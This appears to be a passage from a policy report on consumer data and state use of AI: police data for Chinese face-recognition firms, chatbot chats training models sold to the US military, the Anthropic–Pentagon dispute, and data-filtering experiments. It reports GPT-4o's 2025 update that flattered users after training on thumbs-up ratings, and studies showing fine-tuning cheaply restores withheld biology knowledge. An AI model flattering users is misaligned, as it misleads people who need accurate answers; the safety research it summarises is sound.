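Data can also flow from the state to consumer products. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied whether access to police data helped Chinese face-recognition companies develop commercial software, such as programs that track shoppers through a store. A company that analyses street-camera footage for a police force may get access to far more faces than it could collect itself.

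They identified 7,837 face-recognition firms, close to the whole industry, and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. To measure output, they counted the new software and major upgrades that firms must register with a ministry. They checked these records against Megvii's stock-market prospectus and found all 103 products it listed.

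The contracts do not record how much data was shared, so Beraja and colleagues estimated it from the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per person in the local area, because a dense network films the same face many times. They called a police contract data-rich if the area had more cameras per person than the median area, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because any government contract brings money and prestige as well as data. The study therefore compared the growth of firms with the two kinds of contract. If R₁ and R₂ are the average outputs of firms with data-rich contracts before and after signing, and S₁ and S₂ those of firms with data-scarce contracts, the effect of the extra data is roughly

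(R₂ − R₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

Benefits that come with any police contract appear in both brackets, so they cancel out. The full method also adjusts for fixed differences between firms and for changes over time that affect all firms.

Firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones. Their output of government software rose too, so police work did not simply draw engineers away from commercial products. Before the contracts, the two groups' output had moved in parallel. Beraja and colleagues tested whether capital, reputation, different tasks, new markets or local political connections could explain the gap, and concluded that they could not.

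The study's weakest point is that it does not observe any footage reaching a company's training set. One contract, from Heilongjiang province, required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million face images, but that does not show whether the company could keep any of the data or the trained model. The economists accept that they cannot tell reused data from a reused model. The result would be the same if a police force kept all its footage on its own computers and let the supplier keep the trained model.

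Another possible problem is that the neural network that sorted software by customer, with a median accuracy of 72%, may have counted some government products as commercial. This could overstate the increase in commercial products, because data-rich contracts also increased government products. The economists reduced this risk by counting as commercial only products clearly meant for commercial buyers, and they report that the network was very accurate on government software. The direction of the finding looks sound, but the figure of two products is approximate and doesn't measure their quality or profitability.

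*Has Access to Government Data Given China's AI Firms an Innovation Edge*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, states that government data helped Chinese firms become global leaders, which goes beyond this evidence. The study it summarizes compared Chinese firms with each other, so it cannot show how much of their lead over foreign rivals came from police data. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which local unrest leads governments to buy more face recognition, which helps them suppress further unrest. Their demand can also stimulate innovation that spreads to other uses.

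### Consumer data, state data and other countries

The economists' model also bears on the opposite flow. It treats a firm's commercial output q_c and government output q_g as products of the same data:

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c)  and  q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)

In the model, d_g is government data, d_p is data from private sources, s is any other input the two kinds of product can share, such as tools for handling large datasets, and n_c and n_g are the staff and equipment specific to each. The study estimated how q_c responds to d_g. The use of consumer app data in police tools would appear as the response of q_g to d_p, which the model allows for but the study did not measure.

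For Chinese face recognition that response may be small, because Beraja and colleagues argue that private data was not a close substitute for government data. They quote a founder of a leading Chinese AI company who called government data "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us". Voice may be different, because the 70,000 voice patterns in Anhui were few compared with iFlytek's 890 million users, which made the company's apps the larger potential source. No one has measured the flow of voice data from the apps to the police. The scale is also unknown for WeChat, which blacklisted the test files every time in the experiments, because they did not measure how many real users' files it has blacklisted.

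Compared with China, a police contract in the United States would add less to the data a technology company could get elsewhere, and consumer data would matter more to the police, because Facebook and Google probably have the largest collections of faces there. China's controls on mapping data make it hard for a private company there to do what Niantic did. Companies in many countries use hash lists to block known images of child abuse, so WeChat's mechanism could work anywhere. Citizen Lab knew of no other platform that monitored one group of users to strengthen the censorship of another. That practice depends on a government that demands political censorship and a company with users both inside and outside that government's reach.

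The findings of Beraja and colleagues would apply best in places where the state holds data that companies cannot get, such as medical records in a country with a national health service. How well they apply would also depend on whether a supplier may keep a model it trained on an agency's data.

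## Chatbot conversations and models sold to armed forces

Like iFlytek, the leading chatbot companies have both consumers and state security agencies as customers. People use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help with homework, code and private worries, and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) uses versions of all three. The department also used Anthropic's Claude until a dispute in 2026.

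### How a conversation improves a model

The simplest way to use a chat is as text for further training. A log contains the user's request, the model's reply and often a correction. A developer can fine-tune on the exchanges that went well, or keep only the request and pay an expert to write a better reply. The request is usually more valuable than the reply, because it shows how people phrase what they want, while training a model on its own replies mostly teaches it what it already does.

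Ratings work through a second network, the reward model, which reads a request and a reply and outputs a score r. To train it, the developer shows people two replies, A and B, and records which one they prefer. The usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Thumbs-up ratings can be used similarly, by predicting the chance of a thumbs-up from a single reply's score.

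The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model. In theory, the best result multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score, so a slight preference among users can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 55% of users prefer a flattering reply to a blunt one. The scores then differ by 0.2. If the original model gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model will give the flattering one about 88% of the time.

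A company can also learn from chats which tasks people want done and where its model fails. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used software to sort users' messages by topic without people reading them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work. A company can build tests and buy expert data for the most common tasks.

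Finally, subscribers help pay for models that armed forces later use, even if they have opted out of training. OpenAI's finance chief said in late 2024 that about three quarters of its revenue came from consumer subscriptions. A Pentagon agreement that Anthropic won in July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is small compared with what leading developers spend.

### Measurements of the gain

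Developers have published few figures on how much user data improves their models. The clearest early evidence is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The requests used to train it came largely from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website, and about 40 contractors wrote and ranked replies. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

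That comparison mixes the effect of real requests with the effect of the contractors' work. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language exercises, and contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. But a version of InstructGPT trained on the written answers and not the rankings did only slightly better than the FLAN model, so most of the gain seems to have come from the rankings, which paid staff supplied. The tests also used requests from the same website, which favoured a model trained on such requests.

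*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, trained a reward model on signals from its users' conversations and used it to discard low-scoring replies. In trials with groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and over 30% more users came back. This is a large effect on how much people enjoy a chat, but it is little evidence of whether the model would be any better at reading an intelligence report.

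User ratings can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

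The episode shows that consumer ratings changed the behaviour of a major model, but OpenAI did not publish how much each change to the model contributed. It also suggests that consumer ratings would be a poor guide for a military tool, because an officer who asks whether a plan will work needs an accurate answer, even an unwelcome one.

Outsiders cannot tell how many chats survive a company's filters or what share of the training data they make up. They also cannot measure how a model would have performed without those chats, since only the company could train that version. The InstructGPT reward model learned from about 33,000 requests. ChatGPT users sent that many messages roughly every second in mid-2025, so by then the companies had far more chats than they needed for common tasks. Unusual chats are the most likely to be useful for further training.

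### What companies may do with the chats

The main providers' published terms at the end of 2025 were broadly alike, though companies revise them often.

| Product | Trains on consumer chats by default? | How a user can stop it | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
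| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Turn off the training setting | Up to five years if it may train on them, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, for adults | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Meta AI | Yes | No general switch, but people in the European Union can object | No fixed period |
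| Grok (xAI) | Yes | Turn off the training setting, or use a private chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Turn off the training setting | No fixed period, on servers in China |

Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. That month it asked existing users whether to allow it, in a pop-up window with the switch already set to on. People who clicked through quickly will have agreed without meaning to.

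At both OpenAI and Anthropic, rating a reply sends the company the whole conversation, which it may use for training even if the user has opted out. Courts can also require a company to keep chats it promised to delete. In 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* made OpenAI keep users' deleted chats for several months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on business accounts by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change to its training policy expressly excluded its government product, Claude Gov. In the court case over the 2026 dispute, neither side contested that Anthropic cannot see the Defense Department's prompts. Consumer data can therefore end up in military models without the military's own conversations being used to train consumer ones.

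### Which models the armed forces receive

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to help it develop AI for national security missions. By the autumn of 2026, its staff chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, offered models from three of them: Google's Gemini for Government, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok from Starshield AI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The platform is open to about 3 million people, and the main uses of ChatGPT Mil there are paperwork tasks such as planning, policy and logistics.

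Classified military work is separate and closer to combat. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. Users of Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir now runs, had switched months earlier and were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

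In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. Anyone can download the models' weights, so other armed forces can obtain them too. Shortly before Meta gave this permission, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot on an early Llama model, which Meta's terms forbade. In 2025 Reuters quoted a senior US official who said that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official offered no public proof, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

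Llama is also the best-documented example of consumer chats being used to train a model that defence contractors may use. Meta stated that Llama 3's training data contained no Meta user data. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, it listed public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with Meta AI among the sources. Llama 4's training on this data and the permission for defence contractors to use it are documented, but its use by an armed force for anything important is not.

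The other suppliers sell adapted versions, and it is less clear what these have in common with the consumer products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov as dedicated models available to national security users since March 2025. The commercial Claude's safeguards can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov's usage policy also permits more, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

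In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit. The request does not establish what OpenAI delivered. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company does not supply models without safety training for classified work.

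The government versions almost certainly start from the same foundation models as the consumer products and carry over whatever those models learned from chats, because changing how often a model refuses takes only fine-tuning. The inference that a government model learned from consumer chats is strong for ChatGPT Mil, since OpenAI has trained on those chats by default for years. It is weak for the first Claude Gov models, which came out months before Anthropic began doing so. The suppliers have not published training histories that would confirm whether these models learned from consumer chats.

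### Bought data and the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what a finished model may be used to do with other people's data. In talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which began in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second treats it as essential.

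Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons two days later (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He supported lawful foreign intelligence and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, but judged current models too unreliable for them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

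This is the trade in app data described earlier, with analysis by a language model added at the end. An analyst using Locate X could follow one phone at a time, but a language model can read and combine many kinds of records on many people at once. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports the view of Oliver Stephenson, of the Federation of American Scientists, that surveillance used to be limited by the ability to collect data and is now limited by the ability to analyse it.

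Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). According to *The New York Times*, as cited by The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic agreed in the final talks that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic eavesdropping agency, could use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The company would not agree to the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans.

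The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* reports that Michael had pressed for permission to process such data, including location and browsing histories. These accounts are compatible with Parnell's denial if the Pentagon does not consider analyzing legally bought records to be mass surveillance. If so, a promise to obey the law would not have addressed Anthropic's objection, which was to what the law allows.

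*The Atlantic* reported that the data the Pentagon might have cross-referenced included chatbot queries, search histories and card transactions. If that is right, intelligence analysts could use a person's chats directly, in addition to their use as training data. The chats need not be sold by the chatbot company. In December 2025 the security firm Koi found that browser extensions with about 8 million users were copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and passing them on for marketing. No evidence has appeared that a US agency bought these chats.

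### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that the contract originally restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which left room for data bought from brokers. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

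The Pentagon accepted a written limit on surveillance in its agreement with OpenAI, though it had reportedly refused to give up the same activity in its talks with Anthropic. There are several possible reasons. The limit covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that these words could make it much less effective when Americans' records turn up in a large dataset collected for another purpose. The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which are the most likely to analyse bulk data and would need a separate contract. Finally, after a public row, the Pentagon may have found it easier to make a concession to a company that had already signed.

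OpenAI says that it runs its own safety software on the system and can check whether the military respects its limits. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and the company had no means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used Claude.

Neither company's published terms deal with the use of consumer chats as training data. OpenAI's clause restricts what the military may do with personal records but does not mention the conversations used to train the model.

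### Two courts on the risk from a supplier

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once the Pentagon has a copy of a Claude model, the company cannot change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

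The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises its reasoning. The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic argued that it has no remote off switch for Claude. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term.

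That reasoning would apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer decides how its next model will behave. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in dissent. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands for now. The NSA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, weeks after the designation, but it is unclear whether it continued to do so after the September ruling.

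## Whether withholding the data withholds the capability

Consumer data helped train Niantic's positioning models, Ever's face recognition and, very probably, some of the chatbots the Pentagon uses. Without that data, buyers might still have got the same product later, a worse one, or much the same one built from other sources. Paravision's replacement of its Ever-trained model is the only case so far that comes close to testing this, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

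### Measuring what a dataset adds

The direct way to value a dataset is to train a model with and without it, changing nothing else, which researchers call leave-one-out. The result depends on what other data is available. If two photo collections teach a model the same things, each looks worthless because removing it alone doesn't hurt performance, though removing both would. Data Shapley, a method from game theory, corrects for this by averaging a dataset's contribution over every combination of the others. With 20 datasets, that means training about a million models, which is impractical for large ones. Leave-one-out is the more relevant measure for a regulator who can restrict one company's data while everyone else's stays available.

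*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured what language models lose when developers respect websites' requests not to be crawled. The team trained two models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One learned from a whole web collection and the other from the same collection without the 8% of text whose owners had opted out. Removing that text made no visible difference: the models averaged 42.5% and 42.8% respectively on ten standard tests. Dropping 1,158 news publishers as well left the average at 42.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because other sites republish the same facts.

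Medicine was a partial exception. In a longer run, a model that received the withheld medical text near the end of training scored 63.0% on biomedical questions, against 61.4% without it. The shorter run showed no gain. The models were small, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would be wider in larger ones.

Training twice is expensive, so developers often estimate the loss from a learning curve. For many kinds of model, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

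error = k · n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, k is a constant for the task, and α describes how quickly the error falls as data is added. Keeping only a fraction f of the data multiplies the developer's error by f^(−α).

| Data lost | Rise in error if α = 0.1 | If α = 0.19 | If α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| 90% | 26% | 55% | 100% |

The middle column comes from a real model that does much the same job as Niantic's. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Meta and the University of Oxford that takes ordinary images and estimates where each camera stood and how far away everything is. Increasing the training data from 2,000 image sequences to 2 million reduced the error from 0.275 to 0.073, a factor of 3.8 for a thousandfold increase in data, which gives an α of about 0.19.

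The curve also gives a rough estimate of the value of Niantic's scans. The full VGGT-Ω training set has about 4 million scenes. Adding the 10 million places that players filmed would make it 3.5 times as large and, if the curve continued that far, would cut the error by about 21%. This would be a worthwhile improvement but hardly a new capability. The estimate treats the scans as average data, though, and they may be better than average or may largely repeat what the training set already contains.

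### Why rare data is different

A learning curve estimates how much performance would drop if a random sample of the training data were removed, but withholding usually removes a particular kind of data. The total may barely shrink even when none of that kind is left.

Vuong, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *AerialMegaDepth* that DUSt3R, an earlier 3-D model trained on millions of image pairs, could seldom match a photograph taken on the ground with one taken from a drone. It estimated the rotation between the two cameras to within five degrees for only 5% of such pairs. Tourists photograph landmarks from the ground and drones film them from above, but few datasets line up both views of the same place. Vuong and colleagues built one with 132,137 images of 137 landmarks. Fine-tuning DUSt3R on it raised the success rate to 56%.

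A small amount of the right data mattered far more than the curve would suggest. The researchers got it without a company's private archive, by combining aerial views rendered from Google Earth's 3-D models with photographs that tourists had put online. Fine-tuning on an existing synthetic city brought the success rate to 18%, the Google Earth renderings alone to 31%, and the renderings with the tourists' photographs to 56%. Real pictures taken by ordinary people still made a large difference, although these were public.

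The task is close to what Niantic Spatial and Vantor want from their joint system, in which a drone and a soldier share coordinates. A rival without player scans could at least start on it.

### Substitutes for private images

The best evidence on positioning comes from *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained only on public academic datasets. Real depth measurements are often noisy or incomplete, so the researchers first trained a "teacher" model entirely on synthetic scenes and used its estimates to fill in the gaps. The final model was 35.7% more accurate at estimating camera position and direction than VGGT, the predecessor of VGGT-Ω and the best model until then.

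VGGT-Ω has since overtaken it with the help of private data. Wang and colleagues started with about 40 million "Internet-style" videos from an internal collection and kept the 800,000 for which software could work out reliable camera positions. They compared their model with Depth Anything 3 at the same size, a billion weights. The scores below, out of 100, measure how often each model gets the relative position of two cameras right, with partial credit for errors of up to 30 degrees.

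| Test set | Depth Anything 3 | VGGT-Ω |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Scenes (still) | 78.2 | 82.4 |
| NRGBD (still) | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| ETH3D (still) | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| DyCheck (moving) | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Sintel (moving) | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| TUM-Dynamic (moving) | 62.7 | 82.8 |

The model built from public data is close behind on still scenes. It is about 20 points worse on two of the three tests with movement, which would matter to an army because its targets and surroundings often move. The private videos may explain part of that gap, but the two models also differ in design. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of only one portion of the private videos. Using unlabelled videos from the same collection for a tenth of the training cut the error from 0.073 to 0.070, about 4%.

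Public data can also come from consumer products. VGGT-Ω starts from DINOv3, a general image model by Meta whose weights anyone can download. Meta drew the model's main training set of 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). One of the roughly 30 public datasets used for VGGT-Ω, Mapfree, is a small set of scans that Niantic released to researchers. A developer who avoids every private archive may still depend on photographs that people took for their friends or for a game.

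Some positioning needs very little learned knowledge. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) found that structure from motion, an older geometric technique, still gives the most accurate camera positions, though it is much slower than learned models. According to *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (2026), learned models lag well behind in scenes that suit classical methods and are useful mainly where those methods fail. Classical methods often fail when there are few images, blank walls or very different viewpoints, all of which soldiers can expect to encounter.

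Developers can also make images that are hard to collect. *AerialMetric* (2026) describes about 18,000 synthetic drone views, rendered from Google Earth's models at heights of 70 to 300 metres, with exact distances for training. *Empowering Feed-Forward Reconstruction Models with Metric Scale via Satellite Images* (2026) uses satellite images to locate a ground camera and recover the true size of a scene. None of these substitutes has the close, repeated, street-level coverage that McClendon values in the player data, and no published test compares a model trained on the scans with one trained on substitutes.

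### Substitutes for players and faces

A program that acts, for example by steering a robot or a game character, learns best from recordings that pair what a person saw with what the person did. Most gameplay videos show only the screen. General Intuition, a company that trains on clips from a consumer app for gamers, has a private source of paired recordings. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, identifies a public source in videos where players display a small picture of their controller in a corner, with the pressed buttons lit up.

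NitroGen, a model that plays video games, was trained on gameplay videos that show a picture of the player's controller on screen. Its developers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a second network to read the controller, which identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. After they discarded stretches in which the player did little, 40,000 hours remained, covering more than 1,000 games. They hid the controller picture while training NitroGen so that it could not copy the buttons from the screen. Without further training on any particular game, NitroGen completed between 38% and 62% of its tasks on average, depending on the type of game and task.

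Pretraining on the videos also helped the model play games it had never seen. With 30 hours of recordings from a new 3-D action game, the pretrained model completed 73.3% of combat tasks, while an identical model trained from scratch completed 48.3%. This 52% relative gain is the paper's headline figure. The gap was smaller on tasks specific to that game, at 66.6% against 63.3%, and the advantage averaged 10% in another game. Public video can therefore teach a general ability to play, but Magne and colleagues did not compare it with a company's exact records of every button press, so the value of private logs remains unknown.

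Face recognition has the longest record of attempts to do without real people's photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that a system trained on SynFace, an early set of computer-generated faces, averaged 74.75% accuracy, compared with 94.79% for one trained on the real dataset CASIA-WebFace. The synthetic faces therefore led to nearly five times as many errors. By July 2025, *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) had reported the first synthetic set to beat CASIA-WebFace on five standard tests, although it still trailed on a harder test even with 12 million images. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) concludes from such results that synthetic faces can become the normal basis for face recognition.

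That conclusion looks premature. CASIA-WebFace has only about half a million photographs. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) got its best results from WebFace4M, a real set several times larger. The synthetic runner-up, Arc2Face, reached 95.99% on the mainstream tests, but its developers had trained it on 42 million real images. With synthetic faces, a developer doesn't need photographs of any particular company's users, but so far the strongest generators have been trained on photographs of real people.

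### Removing a subject before training

The evidence so far suggests that other sources can often replace the data a developer lacks. Experiments on data filtering suggest otherwise, because they remove an entire subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model trained without certain biology texts can be kept from learning that biology later. The researchers had another model list the key terms in about 24,000 scientific papers on topics related to biological weapons. Their strict filter removed every training document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller one used in the last phase of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each model.

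The filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Based on the learning curve, removing that many at random would raise error by only 1% to 3%. Instead, the filtered models fell to roughly the level of chance when they had to judge possible answers to biology questions one at a time, though their general knowledge did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that a model could guess, because a model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice version just by choosing the longest answer.

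The researchers then tested whether an attacker with the models' weights could restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

Filtering has limits, however. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the models trained on filtered data used it well. Filtering also does little against general tendencies such as abusive language, and they suspect it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds practical obstacles at a larger scale, including the cost of checking huge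 datasets and the difficulty of judging text in many languages.

In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They took out individual tokens, so a page about sweet potatoes could lose only its remarks on vaccines. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30.

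Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training models of five sizes without viral proteins. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a model might infer dangerous properties from harmless sequences, and the filtered models could do this only partly.

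Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Researchers are still working on making the effect of withholding data last, and *DETER* (2026) tests whether developers can use the excluded data during training to make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

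The low price applies only if the attacker already has suitable data. The data may be the greater expense, since the biology papers and test questions O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost more than $200,000 to produce. Withholding data therefore works best when nobody with the model can get the data elsewhere. For consumer data, this depends on whether one company is the only source.

### From text to images

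Results about biology text apply only partly to photographs. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model trained without them cannot easily deduce it. Recognising faces or judging distance is a general skill that a model can learn from almost any large set of pictures. The protein experiments show that filtering can work outside ordinary language, but proteins from different virus families differ more than holiday photographs from two apps do.

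*Opt-In Art* (2024) tested an image generator trained on photographs but no paintings or drawings. After further training on a few works by one artist, it imitated the artist's style about as well as leading models trained on huge quantities of art, according to user ratings and automatic measures. The general skills it had learned from photographs carried over to art, so a few examples were enough. A military developer with a good general vision model might likewise need only a small set of its own pictures to adapt it to tanks or trenches. No comparable published experiment covers scans or location records.

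The filtering studies also remove every document on a subject, whereas a rule against one photo app or dating site would remove one source among many. A better comparison is the study by Fan and colleagues, in which leaving out news publishers made almost no difference.

### Possible, sooner or cheaper

Consumer data can make a capability possible, bring it about sooner, or make it cheaper. The evidence differs by capability, and several of these conclusions are inferences.

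| Capability | Possible without the consumer data? | Sooner because of it? | Cheaper because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that compares faces | Yes | Probably, in the 2010s | Yes |
| Identifying a particular stranger | Not without a picture of that person | Yes | Yes |
| Positioning in places nobody has scanned | Yes, with weaker results on moving scenes | Unclear | Probably |
| Precise positioning at the landmarks players scanned | Yes, if someone films them again | Yes | Yes, by a wide margin |
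| Playing games and similar control tasks | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| A general chatbot | Yes | Little evidence | Probably |

Timing matters most for face recognition. Facebook trained DeepFace on its users' tagged photographs in 2014, but synthetic faces did not match even a modest real dataset until 2025. A company without such photographs in 2014 could have scraped the web, as others did, but those pictures were also mostly taken by ordinary people for other purposes. Developers could do without any one company's collection, but none has replaced the public's photographs as a whole.

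Identifying a stranger is the exception in the table because it depends on having that person's picture in the gallery. Clearview cannot replace a missing picture with synthetic training data, so withholding pictures does work here, but only for the person whose pictures are withheld.

For positioning, the clearest effect of withholding the data is higher cost. If a paid worker needed ten minutes for each place, including travel, and earned $20 an hour, one visit to each of the 10 million places would cost about $33 million. Visiting each place 10 to 30 times, as players did, would cost between $330 million and $1 billion. Niantic compensated players mostly with game rewards. A government could afford part of this, but it would instead send people or drones to the places it cared about.

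The InstructGPT results suggest that paid raters can provide most of what a chatbot developer would get from users' ratings, and public text supplies the general knowledge. Users' chats mainly save the developer the expense of finding out what people ask. For speech, no published experiment shows how well iFlytek's police products would work without the recordings from its apps.

A rule that only makes a capability more expensive would restrain a small police force, or a start-up that sells to one, far more than a major military. The US and Chinese armed forces can pay for new data and wait for it, but smaller organizations often cannot.

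## Whether anyone can tell what a model was trained on

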